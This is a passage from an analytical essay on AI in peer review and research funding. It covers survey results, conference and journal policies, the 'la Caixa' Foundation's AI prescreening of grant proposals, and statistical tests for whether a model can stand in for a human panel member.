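Authors have been less impressed by AI reviews. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, surveyed scientists whose papers had gone through Review Commons, a service that organises human reviews of preprints without accepting or rejecting them. The scientists also received a review from an AI tool called qed, and 109 of them rated both kinds of review on seven qualities. In this survey, which Li cites, human reviews did better on five of the qualities: insight, detail, use of evidence, constructiveness and finding the most relevant gaps.

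The comparison favoured the human reviewers, because each author weighed one AI review against the combined comments of usually three people. The authors also knew which review came from the AI. The researchers had interests on both sides, since Lemberger runs Review Commons and the other two founded qed.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports the much larger AAAI survey, which favoured the AI reviews. A system with web search and coding tools reviewed every paper in the main track, and the survey then drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. The AI reviews did well on technical accuracy and suggestions for research, but as Baumann and colleagues note, respondents also thought them more likely than human reviews to contain technical errors.

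Lemberger and colleagues also asked authors how they would like to use AI. The most popular choice was checking their own manuscript before submission, followed by helping reviewers check their reports. Very few wanted a fast journal that relied on AI reviews, even with an editor overseeing it. Concerns about quality may explain some of that reluctance, but one respondent wrote that judging how authors deal with AI comments should remain a human editor's job.

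### What accuracy would not settle

The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the model, but the argument about quality needs new evidence whenever a better model appears. For example, Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, and King and Worthington were already using Opus 4.8.

Even a model that applied a standard perfectly would need someone to choose the standard. AIPR calculates its overall score as a weighted average in which novelty counts twice as much as rigour. That might suit a conference looking for new ideas, but a journal that publishes replications would want something closer to the reverse. Both weightings are legitimate, so a more accurate model would not settle the choice between them. Baumann and colleagues point out that research communities use peer review to shape the direction of their fields, and they consider handing this role to AI a risky transfer of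 power.

Someone must also answer for the result. An author whose paper is rejected can ask an editor for reasons. An organisation can remove a careless reviewer or switch off a model, but only the reviewer has a reputation or career to lose. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgment to a person.

An appeal may claim that the facts are wrong or that the standard should not apply. In 2026, ICLR used software to find references to papers that don't exist. The software often raised false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could still appeal. A perfect checker would make appeals about facts unnecessary. But an author might also argue that a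 paper deserves an exception, perhaps because its method is too new for the usual tests, and someone must have the authority to grant it.

Confidentiality and consent raise different problems. A reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a commercial service may expose the authors' ideas, and some authors don't want a model to read their work at all. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. A journal can address many of these concerns by running a model on its own computers and asking authors for permission. Confidentiality and consent limit how an organisation may use models, but they don't require people to make the judgments.

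### The rules in 2026

In May 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* collected the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

| Reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

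The conferences that partly allow AI mostly let reviewers use it for help with language. The medical journals are more concerned with confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 that partly allow AI forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts. Most medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026). In January 2026, the committee added a section on AI that covers authors, reviewers and editors.

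The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has one of the most detailed policies on language models in peer review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that the conference wrote two sets of rules because some researchers see AI as a chance to improve peer review and others see it as a grave danger. Authors can insist on reviewers who use no language models. If they don't, their reviewers may use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but only with tools that limit data retention and don't train on the data. ICML still forbids these reviewers to ask a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, and holds them responsible for everything they submit.

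Other conferences also put responsibility on the reviewer. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* at QIP, a quantum information conference, requires reviewers to form their own judgment and answer for every score. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to submit their original, self-written assessment alongside the final version. Senior organisers can compare the two, and reviewers who have a model write the original assessment risk having their own papers rejected.

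Appeals have received less attention. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* examines 15 policy documents from ten publishers and conferences and finds no appeal or complaint procedure specifically for AI. Authors can still use general channels. ICLR (2025), for example, told authors to alert the chairs, with evidence, if a review was full of false claims or invented references.

The rules are also hard to enforce. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers used language models after agreeing not to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) warns that the gap between policy and practice will keep growing unless journals agree on clearer rules. A fifth of ICLR's reviews were apparently written entirely by AI, so a rule that people must make the judgments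 doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Human panels can be unaccountable too

Human reviewers, however, seldom answer for their judgments either. Most are anonymous, so an author can't confront the person whose low score led to a rejection. Conferences punish reviewers for misconduct or very poor work, but not for an honest judgment that turns out to be wrong. Even when the NeurIPS chairs learned that a second committee had reached the opposite decision, they rarely thought that committee was right. Li, who wants to keep human review free of AI influence, concedes that journals can't hold reviewers accountable for using AI, because anyone accused can claim to have used it only to polish a draft.

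Anonymity protects reviewers from outside pressure. In November 2025, a software flaw exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR papers. ICLR found that outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The conference restored the earlier scores and gave every paper a new area chair. Publishing their names would make reviewers more answerable to authors, but also easier to threaten.

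In some ways a model is easier to examine than a panel. An organisation can publish its prompt and model version, as Baumann and colleagues recommend. It can also rerun the model with one detail changed, such as the author's university, to see whether the score changes. A panel can't repeat its judgment in the same way because its members remember the paper. But finding a bias this way is only useful if someone has the power to act on it.

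At ICLR, that person is the area chair, who reads the reviews and the authors' response, forms an independent view and writes up the decision. The chair doesn't have to follow the reviewers' scores, and could do the same job with scores from a model. The argument about responsibility therefore requires only a person with enough authority and time to overrule the scores, even if a model produces them.

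## The case for models that screen and people who decide

Supporters of a middle position would let models do some of the sorting while people keep the final say. They would use models where a mistake does little harm or can be reversed, and people where it can't. If a screening model wrongly keeps a weak proposal, a few experts spend some hours on it and then reject it, but if the model wrongly removes a strong one, nobody may ever find out. The usual design therefore has the model flag only the submissions it rates lowest, and a person reviews those before any are rejected.

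Funders are under growing pressure to screen applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that 12 research funders received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

### Why a weak score can still be useful

Removing weak submissions requires less accuracy than choosing winners. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Because proposals are normally confidential, they used models small enough for a funder to run on its own computers. The models' scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.22 on average. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27b, reached 0.33 from titles and summaries alone, a little over half the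 correlation between two reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that such scores might still help with triage or breaking ties.

A rough calculation supports them on triage. Suppose the model's scores and the experts' scores both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.33, and the funder wants the proposals the experts would put in the top 5%. The model's own top 5% would include only about 15% of these. If the funder instead discarded the 15% of proposals that the model scored lowest, it would lose about 4% of the ones it wanted, compared with 15% if it discarded proposals at random. The score is therefore fairly safe for removing the weakest proposals but nearly useless for picking the best. The 4% loss still matters, though, and the Swedish data are old and come from a small sample.

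Screening also leaves the hardest part of the work to the panel. The consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the choices that matter in a competitive call are often between proposals in the middle of the distribution, and a model that can only recognise very weak proposals cannot help with those.

### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used AI since 2023 to screen applications to its main biomedical programme, which funds about one proposal in twenty. Grants are up to €500,000 for a single organisation and up to €1 million for a consortium. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), written by foundation staff and contractors, describes the system.

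Three small language models, specialised in biomedical text, read each proposal without the applicants' personal details. The developers trained them on earlier proposals and their reviewers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each model puts a proposal in a top, middle or bottom class. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54. The system flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class.

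Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then check each flagged proposal, knowing that the models flagged it. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing the proposal, it goes to full review with all the unflagged ones. Otherwise, the foundation rejects it.

The foundation tested the system in 2022 alongside its normal process. Every proposal still got a full review that year, so the 2022 removals below are those the system would have made.

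| Round | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Reinstated by reviewers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* excerpts the *Nature* report that gives the 2025 figures for flagged and reinstated proposals. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms the 76 removals and adds that 34 of the remaining 638 proposals won grants. The foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) reports that screening removed 78 of 800 proposals in the latest round, and that one more applicant withdrew after being flagged.

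### Why 38% is not the error rate

The models predict whether a proposal will score badly, and reviewers then decide whether there is any reasonable doubt about removing it. The 38% of flagged proposals that reviewers kept in 2025 were therefore not necessarily model errors.

One doubtful reviewer is enough to reinstate a proposal, which raises the figure. If two reviewers each independently had doubts about 21% of the flagged proposals, 38% of those proposals would have at least one doubtful reviewer (1 − 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.38). The foundation also encourages reviewers to reinstate proposals when unsure, because it considers removing a good proposal much worse than sending a poor one to full review.

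The later results of the reinstated proposals are better evidence about the models. None of the 30 from 2022 reached the interview stage. One of the 35 from 2023 did, but it didn't win a grant. The foundation interviewed about 80 applicants a year, so if these 65 proposals had been of average quality, about ten would have reached that stage. The models were apparently right that most had little chance, and the reviewers were being cautious.

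The 38% also leaves out the most serious errors, the good proposals that both reviewers agreed to remove. The 76 proposals removed in 2025 never received a full review, so the foundation can't know how many would have won grants. The only estimate comes from the 2022 trial, where one of the 86 proposals that the system would have removed (1.2%) went on to win a grant. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which is no higher than the success rate of an average proposal.

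The models' flags were informative. If the models had flagged 116 proposals at random in 2022, about 17 would have reached the interviews. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report only one flagged proposal that reached them, the one that won a grant.

### A shared blind spot

The proposal the system would have wrongly removed was unlike those that usually succeed in the programme. It got mixed reports in full review because some reviewers thought its impact would be too local.

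The two reviewers also made a mistake that the models didn't. The foundation had added 13 proposals that no model had flagged to the pile the reviewers checked. They knew that some had been added, but not which ones. They would have removed one of these, which later won a grant. It too was an unusual project for the programme.

Two cases prove little, but both have a plausible explanation. The models compare a proposal with the programme's past, and the foundation chooses its reviewers partly because they know what the programme normally funds. The models may therefore flag an unconventional proposal, and the reviewers who are supposed to catch the models' mistakes may also think it weak. This matters because the foundation invites unconventional approaches in its own rules. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge the danger and say the reviewers are responsible for recognising the value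 of proposals that the models flag only because they are new.

At a workshop after the trial, the reviewers also worried that knowing about the flag might make them less neutral. The foundation decided against hiding it, because reviewers who didn't know about it would have to read each proposal as thoroughly as in a normal review, and the flag would no longer save them time.

Published totals can reveal a pattern of mistakes even when the individual mistakes stay hidden. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether the system flags women's proposals disproportionately often. The foundation doesn't publish flags by gender, but its combined results for 2025 and 2026 show that 11.5% of proposals led by women dropped out at the screening stage, compared with 9.0% of those led by men. This is weak evidence of bias, because a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time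 in ten, and women and men may apply in different fields. It is still a good reason to keep tracking the figures.

### How much work it saves

Screening saves a modest amount of reviewing. In 2025, the two reviewers made 244 quick checks, two for each of 122 proposals. Removing 76 proposals avoided at least 228 full reviews, since each proposal normally gets three or more. That is about 11% of the full reviews the foundation would otherwise have needed, and each review avoided required roughly one quick check.

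Many reviewers at the workshop doubted that this was worth doing for a programme of this size. Some proposed a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening, which they considered cheaper and fair. The foundation replied that a quick check takes much less effort than a full review, so removing even a few immature proposals helps. It rejected the lottery because about 30% of the proposals reaching full review were still immature, and because the interviews often change the ranking. In the later *Nature* report that Briefly excerpts, Bouzón-Arnáiz, who works for the foundation, gives another reason for screening: good reviewers are hard to find and turn down work if the load is too heavy.

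Screening will save less work if fewer proposals are obviously weak. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that only about 5% of proposals for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships now score below the quality threshold of 70%, down from about 20% in earlier years, and links the drop to applicants writing with language models. A screening model trained on older proposals might flag few of these, even if the underlying ideas are no better than before.

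### Automatic passes and fails at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems, gives its model more authority than the foundation does. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates each application's probability of passing the first screening. The tool passes applications with a high probability, fails those with a low one, and marks the rest "To Review" for a member of staff. Sending uncertain cases to a person is called escalation.

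A wrong pass does little harm, because people review the application at the next stage and can reject it. But no person has to confirm a fail, so a wrong one goes unnoticed unless someone later checks a sample of the tool's decisions. MIT Solve's staff checked 80 automatic passes and fails and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed. In the other two, it had failed one that staff would have passed. When staff looked at those two again, they decided that the tool had been right about one. They still thought the other should have passed, but that it would not have reached the semifinals.

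This is encouraging, but MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 decisions were fails. One mistake in 60 fails would be a much better result than one in 10.

Staff rejected most of the applications marked "To Review", from 59% in the economic category to 73% in health. Only 3% of the marked applications reached the semifinals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve is therefore considering letting the tool reject more applications by itself. This idea has some support, since the marked applications that staff advanced had higher estimated probabilities than the ones they rejected. But staff read the "To Review" applications to find the few that could become semifinalists, and they would no longer read any that the tool moved to "Fail".

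The tool was worse at explaining its decisions than at making them. When the tool and staff both failed an application, staff found at least one wrong reason in the tool's list 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its longer written explanations good enough to send to applicants. An applicant who was rightly rejected could get a false explanation and spend months fixing the wrong thing. MIT Solve has decided not to use the explanations as feedback yet.

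### Advice without a score at AAAI

AAAI tried a more cautious arrangement at its 2026 conference, in which the model neither scored papers nor removed any. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews made no recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The system produced them all in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. Authors, reviewers and chairs could read them, and decision-makers were free to ignore them.

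In the survey that followed, 54% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20% disagreed. Reviewers and chairs saw them as different from human reviews rather than simply better or worse. Of this group, 47% said the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Respondents complained about the AI reviews' nitpicking, weak judgment of the big picture, misreading of equations and tables, and length, which made extra work for everyone. Some feared that the reviews would mislead decision-makers or that human reviewers would gradually lose their skill. Others objected on principle to using AI in peer review.

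The AI reviews could still have influenced the result without giving a score, since a list of serious-sounding flaws can also get a paper rejected. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. But just 12 of this group's 1,434 responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who have much more say over acceptance than ordinary reviewers. Every paper in full review also got an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the AI reviews changed which papers got in.

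The conference reviewed papers in two phases, and senior committee members could use the AI reviews when deciding which papers to promote to the second. Authors could respond to their reviews only if their paper was promoted. A false criticism in an AI review could therefore help to eliminate a paper before its authors had a chance to dispute it.

A chair could make the opposite mistake by treating a favourable AI review as a sign that a paper is sound. To test the system, its developers used a language model to insert 783 flaws, ranging from mathematical errors to exaggerated claims, into published papers. The system's reviews missed 36% of them, compared with 57% for a review from a single prompt.

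### Screening is also a decision

Screening is the final decision for applicants whose proposals it removes, and those proposals get less reading than any others. Critics can therefore argue that "models screen and people decide" describes the process only for applicants who pass the screening.

The foundation's human check is a partial answer. It also has a legal purpose, since EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. But Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the check superficial and say reviewers have an incentive to agree with the models, because they have to justify any disagreement. They therefore argue that applicants must be able to contest a removal, even though applicants can't contest the result of a full review. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for the 2025 round refers applicants to their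 paper but allows no appeal.

The consequences of removal have since become more severe. The 2025 rules allowed applicants removed at the screening stage to take part in future rounds. Then "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) barred the lead researchers on proposals removed in that round from leading a proposal in the next one. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) applies this ban and extends it to the round after. The foundation imposes the same ban on researchers whose proposals score below 5.50 in full review, or below 6.00 in the 2027 round. A researcher can now receive the same ban after a flag and two quick checks as after low scores from three or more experts who read the whole proposal.

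A screening error can also matter much more to the applicant than to the foundation. If the foundation wrongly removes a proposal that would have won a grant, the money goes to the next proposal on the list, which is probably almost as good, so the foundation loses very little. But the applicant may lose up to €1 million and the chance to lead a proposal the following year.

Supporters of screening can reply that full review is harsh too. It rejects about 95% of proposals, and the foundation doesn't hear appeals against it either. Judging by the 2022 trial, an applicant removed by screening had roughly a 1% chance of a grant, so the average loss is small. These applicants also get their answer sooner, because screening in the 2027 round ends in December, while the first stage of full review runs until April. Without screening, reviewers would have less time for the other proposals.

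The foundation could also make screening fairer without giving it up. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (2025), Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, who both work there, list plans to make the algorithm's results easier to explain and to give the public access to it. Applicants could then test a draft before submitting it, although some would probably use the tool to polish the wording rather than improve the research. Allowing appeals to a third expert would add little work. Even if all 76 applicants removed in 2025 had appealed, experts would have done 76 extra readings, compared with the at least 228 reviews that screening saved.

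This reply justifies the loss of a single small chance, but it doesn't justify the ban. A researcher with an unusual idea may have been the one case in 86 that the system got wrong, and the ban stops that researcher from leading a better version of the proposal a year later. The foundation could limit the ban to people whose proposals have had a full review. It would then receive some more weak proposals, but its models are best at finding those.

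## How to test whether a model can take a panel member's place

Researchers often test whether a model rates submissions as well as a panel member does by comparing how closely the model agrees with the average of all the experts with how closely two individual experts agree with each other. This comparison unfairly favors the model, because an average is easier to match than a single expert's rating.

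### Why an average is easier to match

Suppose the true quality of submissions has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Every rater, human or model, gives a score equal to this quality plus random noise with a variance of 3. Each rater's scores then have a variance of 4, of which quality makes up 1, so the scores of any two raters have a correlation of 0.25.

Now suppose 16 people rate each submission and an editor averages their scores. The average contains the same quality as before, but much of the noise cancels out, and its variance falls to 3/16, or 0.19. A model that is exactly as noisy as each person correlates with this average at

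1 / √(4 × 1.19) = 0.46

A researcher who compared 0.46 with 0.25 would think the model was much better than a human expert, when it is no better.

The held-out human baseline corrects the mistake by correlating each person's scores with the average of the other 15. In this example the result is also 0.46, so the model and the people come out equal, as they should.

The model still has a slight advantage, because it is compared with the average of 16 people, while each person is compared with the average of the other 15. This hardly matters here, but on a panel of three the model would reach 0.35 and a person only 0.32. On small panels, it is therefore better to compare the model and the left-out person with the same remaining members.

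If two raters correlate at r, an equally noisy rater should correlate with the average of n others at about

r / √(r + (1 − r) / n)

This makes it possible to check a published comparison without the original ratings.

### Sixteen managers and a model

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) compared a model's scores with those of human experts. Sixteen practising managers and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same AI recommendations for ten business scenarios. Each rater scored every recommendation from 1 to 5 on four criteria: how well it followed the constraints, the quality of its reasoning, how practical it was, and how far the rater agreed with it. This gave 40 scores per rater.

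The managers agreed very little with one another, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.158 between pairs, while Claude's correlation with the managers' average was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compared these figures directly and concluded that Claude matched the group more consistently than any single expert matched another. That conclusion is too strong even without a fairer baseline, because the correlations between pairs of managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, so at least one pair agreed more closely than Claude and the group did.

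With r = 0.158 and n = 16, the formula gives a fair baseline of about 0.34. Claude's 0.715 is still roughly twice that, compared with four and a half times the figure in the original comparison. Even a perfect judge of what the managers' scores had in common would reach only about 0.87, because an average of 16 noisy ratings still contains some noise.

This calculation assumes that the managers were equally noisy and made independent errors. The researchers have all the individual ratings, so they could avoid both assumptions by leaving out each manager in turn.

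The lead also rests on only ten scenarios, and the four scores for each recommendation are not independent observations. Claude's correlation with the managers was about 0.9 for reasoning and for following constraints, but only 0.53 for practicality, which was not statistically significant. The managers' scores averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish better recommendations from worse ones. This may be one reason the managers agreed so little.

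Claude was also much harsher, averaging 3.53. Only 57.5% of its scores fell within one point of the managers' average. Its scores would therefore be safer for ranking than for applying a fixed cutoff.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A fair baseline still doesn't settle how close a model must come to a person before it can do the person's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. An annotator is anyone who rates or labels items. The test requires at least three people who have rated many of the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It has five steps:

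1. Leave out one panel member. For each submission, measure how far this person's rating is from the ratings of the other members, and how far the model's rating is from those same ratings.
2. Calculate the share of submissions on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for online crowd workers.
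4. Run a t-test to check whether the model's share is reliably higher than the person's reduced share. If it is, the model wins against this person.
5. Repeat this for every member, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the members.

Suppose three reviewers give a paper 4, 7 and 8, and the model gives it 6. The researcher leaves out the reviewer who gave it 4. That reviewer's score is 3 and 4 points away from the other two, and the model's score is 1 and 2 points away, so the model is closer to the remaining reviewers on this paper.

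Suppose that, over 200 papers, the reviewer is closer on 45%, the model is closer on 40%, and they tie on 15%. Ties count for both, so the reviewer's share is 0.60 and the model's is 0.55. The expert margin reduces the reviewer's share to 0.40, and the model wins with a p-value of about 0.01, even though the reviewer was closer more often.

The margin therefore strongly affects the result. With a margin of 0.2, no ties and enough papers, a model can be further from the panel than an expert on almost 60% of papers and still win the comparison. Calderon and colleagues tried different margins on four models. Nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

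Calderon and colleagues suggest the widest margin for experts because experts' time costs the most, but they accept any margin that researchers can justify and list the harm from mistakes among the things to consider. In publishing and funding, the harm from a wrong decision can far outweigh the cost of a reviewer's time, so a funder could reasonably choose a margin much smaller than 0.2.

They tried the test on six models from 2024 and ten datasets, three of which had expert raters. On two of those three, no model passed with a basic prompt. One involved choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, and the other involved rating summaries of news articles. With four scored examples in the prompt, two models passed on the summaries. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset, so a panel that scores originality and rigour separately should test the model on each.

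### Passing by giving average scores

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the ideal model under their test gives the average of the panel's ratings. Such a model would never be further from the remaining members' ratings than the member left out. The proof does not establish that a panel's average is the right target. It also suggests a weakness in the test. If panel members' ratings are noisy, a model can do well by giving ratings near the middle of the scale, without knowing anything about the submissions.

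In the earlier example, quality has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 3. Suppose a panel of three gives ratings that follow bell curves, and a "model" gives every submission the overall average score. On about 60% of submissions, the model's score will be closer to the other two members' ratings than the left-out member's rating is. Given enough submissions, the model would pass easily, even though its scores couldn't distinguish the best paper from the worst.

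Similarly, in the tests on news summaries, the experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score of 5 for factual consistency with the article. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s and was the only model to do well on this criterion. Across all four criteria, its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.12.

Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to submissions with rare scores. This would help when most ratings are the same, but a panel should also check whether the model's scores rise and fall with the panel's, which would catch a model that gives every submission the same score.

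### Panels whose members rated different submissions

Journals, funders and conferences usually can't use the Alternative Annotator Test, because their reviewers don't rate enough of the same submissions. At ICLR 2026, each reviewer wrote about four reviews on average. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) solves this problem with a new version of the test, the AltRA-Test. It needs at least three human ratings of each submission, which can come from any reviewers.

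The test draws a random sample of submissions, in which the same submission can appear more than once, and picks three human ratings for each. It measures the agreement within these trios with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one rating in each trio with the model's and measures agreement again. It repeats this procedure hundreds of times with new samples. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

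Omar and colleagues recommend a margin equal to a tenth of the disagreement among the people. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so agreement in the mixed trios must reliably stay above 0.34. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

The AltRA-Test is harder to pass with average scores because it uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In the noise example, the three people have an alpha of 0.25, and the margin allows it to fall to 0.175. Replacing one of them with the model that always gives the same score cuts alpha to about 0.125, so the model fails this test, although it would pass the older one.

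Omar and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the models that were less accurate. They also tested it on one real dataset with known answers, a set of small photographs. Models passed in eight of the nine cases where they were at least as accurate as the average person, and failed in all 36 cases where they were less accurate.

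They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a borderline model is more likely to pass by luck when it gets several attempts.

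Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging how persuasive a text was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. None of the datasets involved choosing papers or grant proposals, so these pass rates are weak evidence of how a model would do on a funding panel.

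A random scorer can pass the AltRA-Test when people hardly agree, because the panel has almost no agreement to lose. If human agreement is 0.05, replacing one of three people with a random scorer lowers it to about 0.02, but the margin allows it to fall to −0.045. In the simulations, random scorers started to pass when agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. The 16 managers, with an average correlation of 0.158, would probably fall below that limit.

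### Submissions that divide the panel

A model might match people well on easy submissions and badly on hard ones, or the reverse. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, therefore sort items by how closely the human raters agreed, and compare the model with a held-out person in each group. They applied this method to three collections of ratings from software engineering:

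- 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three raters each.
- 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code, with six raters each.
- 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability.

For each collection, they started with the model that did best in the original study (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, respectively) and added three newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table gives some of the results, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. "What" is how well a message describes the change, and "why" is how well it explains the reason for it.

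| Material | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest | Original best model with the panel | Three newer models with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45–0.54 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Content of Python code summaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.19 |
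| Contested commit messages, "why" | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Contested Python summaries, content | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.27–0.40 |

The choice of baseline changes the result in two of the rows that cover all the items. GPT-4 seems to beat people at judging the "why" of commit messages (0.75 against 0.69), as does Mistral Large at judging readability (0.28 against 0.23). Both score below a held-out person, although the readability difference isn't statistically significant. The original study of commit messages has the same mistake as the study of the 16 managers. Its researchers found that GPT-4's correlation with the average of six people was close to the correlation between two people, and took this as evidence that GPT-4 was about as good as a person.

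On contested items, the models still seem to have an advantage over a held-out person. For nearly half of the commit messages, the six ratings of the "why" spanned at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the panel was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for a held-out person. On Python summaries that got three different scores from three people, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.41 and a held-out person −0.02. These results may not mean that models are best at the cases that divide experts.

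But choosing items because people disagreed on them guarantees that those people will show poor agreement with each other. Suppose an editor collects the papers that one reviewer gave a 3 and another gave a 7. A third scorer who gives one of these papers a score between 3 and 7 is closer to both reviewers than they are to each other. The third scorer doesn't need to be a better judge, because the editor selected the papers only for disagreement between the first two.

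He et al. tested this by putting a human rater in the model's place. They left out one of the three people who had rated each summary and counted the summary as contested if the other two disagreed. On contested Python summaries, the left-out person seemed to beat the other raters by 0.39, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.30. An ordinary rater can therefore appear superior in the same way, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of better judgment.

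Ratings from three of the six people determined which commit messages were contested, and ratings from the other three provided the baseline. With this split, GPT-4's lead on the "why" of contested messages shrank to 0.03, too small to mean anything.

### Why the newer models did no better

The three newer models scored significantly below the held-out person in every comparison that covered all the items, and they were not consistently better than the older models. This is surprising because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are far more capable than GPT-4. It also seems to conflict with Omar and colleagues' results, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro usually passed.

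The scale may be part of the explanation. Krippendorff's alpha drops if a model is harsher or more generous than the panel, even if it ranks the items in the same order. He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts word for word and didn't adjust the newer models' scores to the panel's scale. In the managers' study, for example, Claude's scores correlated well with the managers' but were about a point lower. The newer models may therefore be better at ranking than these figures suggest.

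The two studies also use different standards. He and colleagues check whether a model is measurably worse than a person, while Omar and colleagues allow it to be slightly worse. GPT-4's agreement with individual raters on the "why" of commit messages was 0.65, compared with 0.69 between people, a small but statistically reliable gap. Replacing one of three people with GPT-4 would lower the group's agreement from 0.69 to roughly 0.66, which is just within the AltRA-Test's margin. A model can be worse than a person and still pass if there is enough data to be sure that the loss is within that margin.

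He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 if the model's ratings are as far from people's as random ratings would be, and 1 if they are as close as people's ratings are to each other. Opus 4.8's ratings of commit messages scored 0.79 for "what" and 0.76 for "why".

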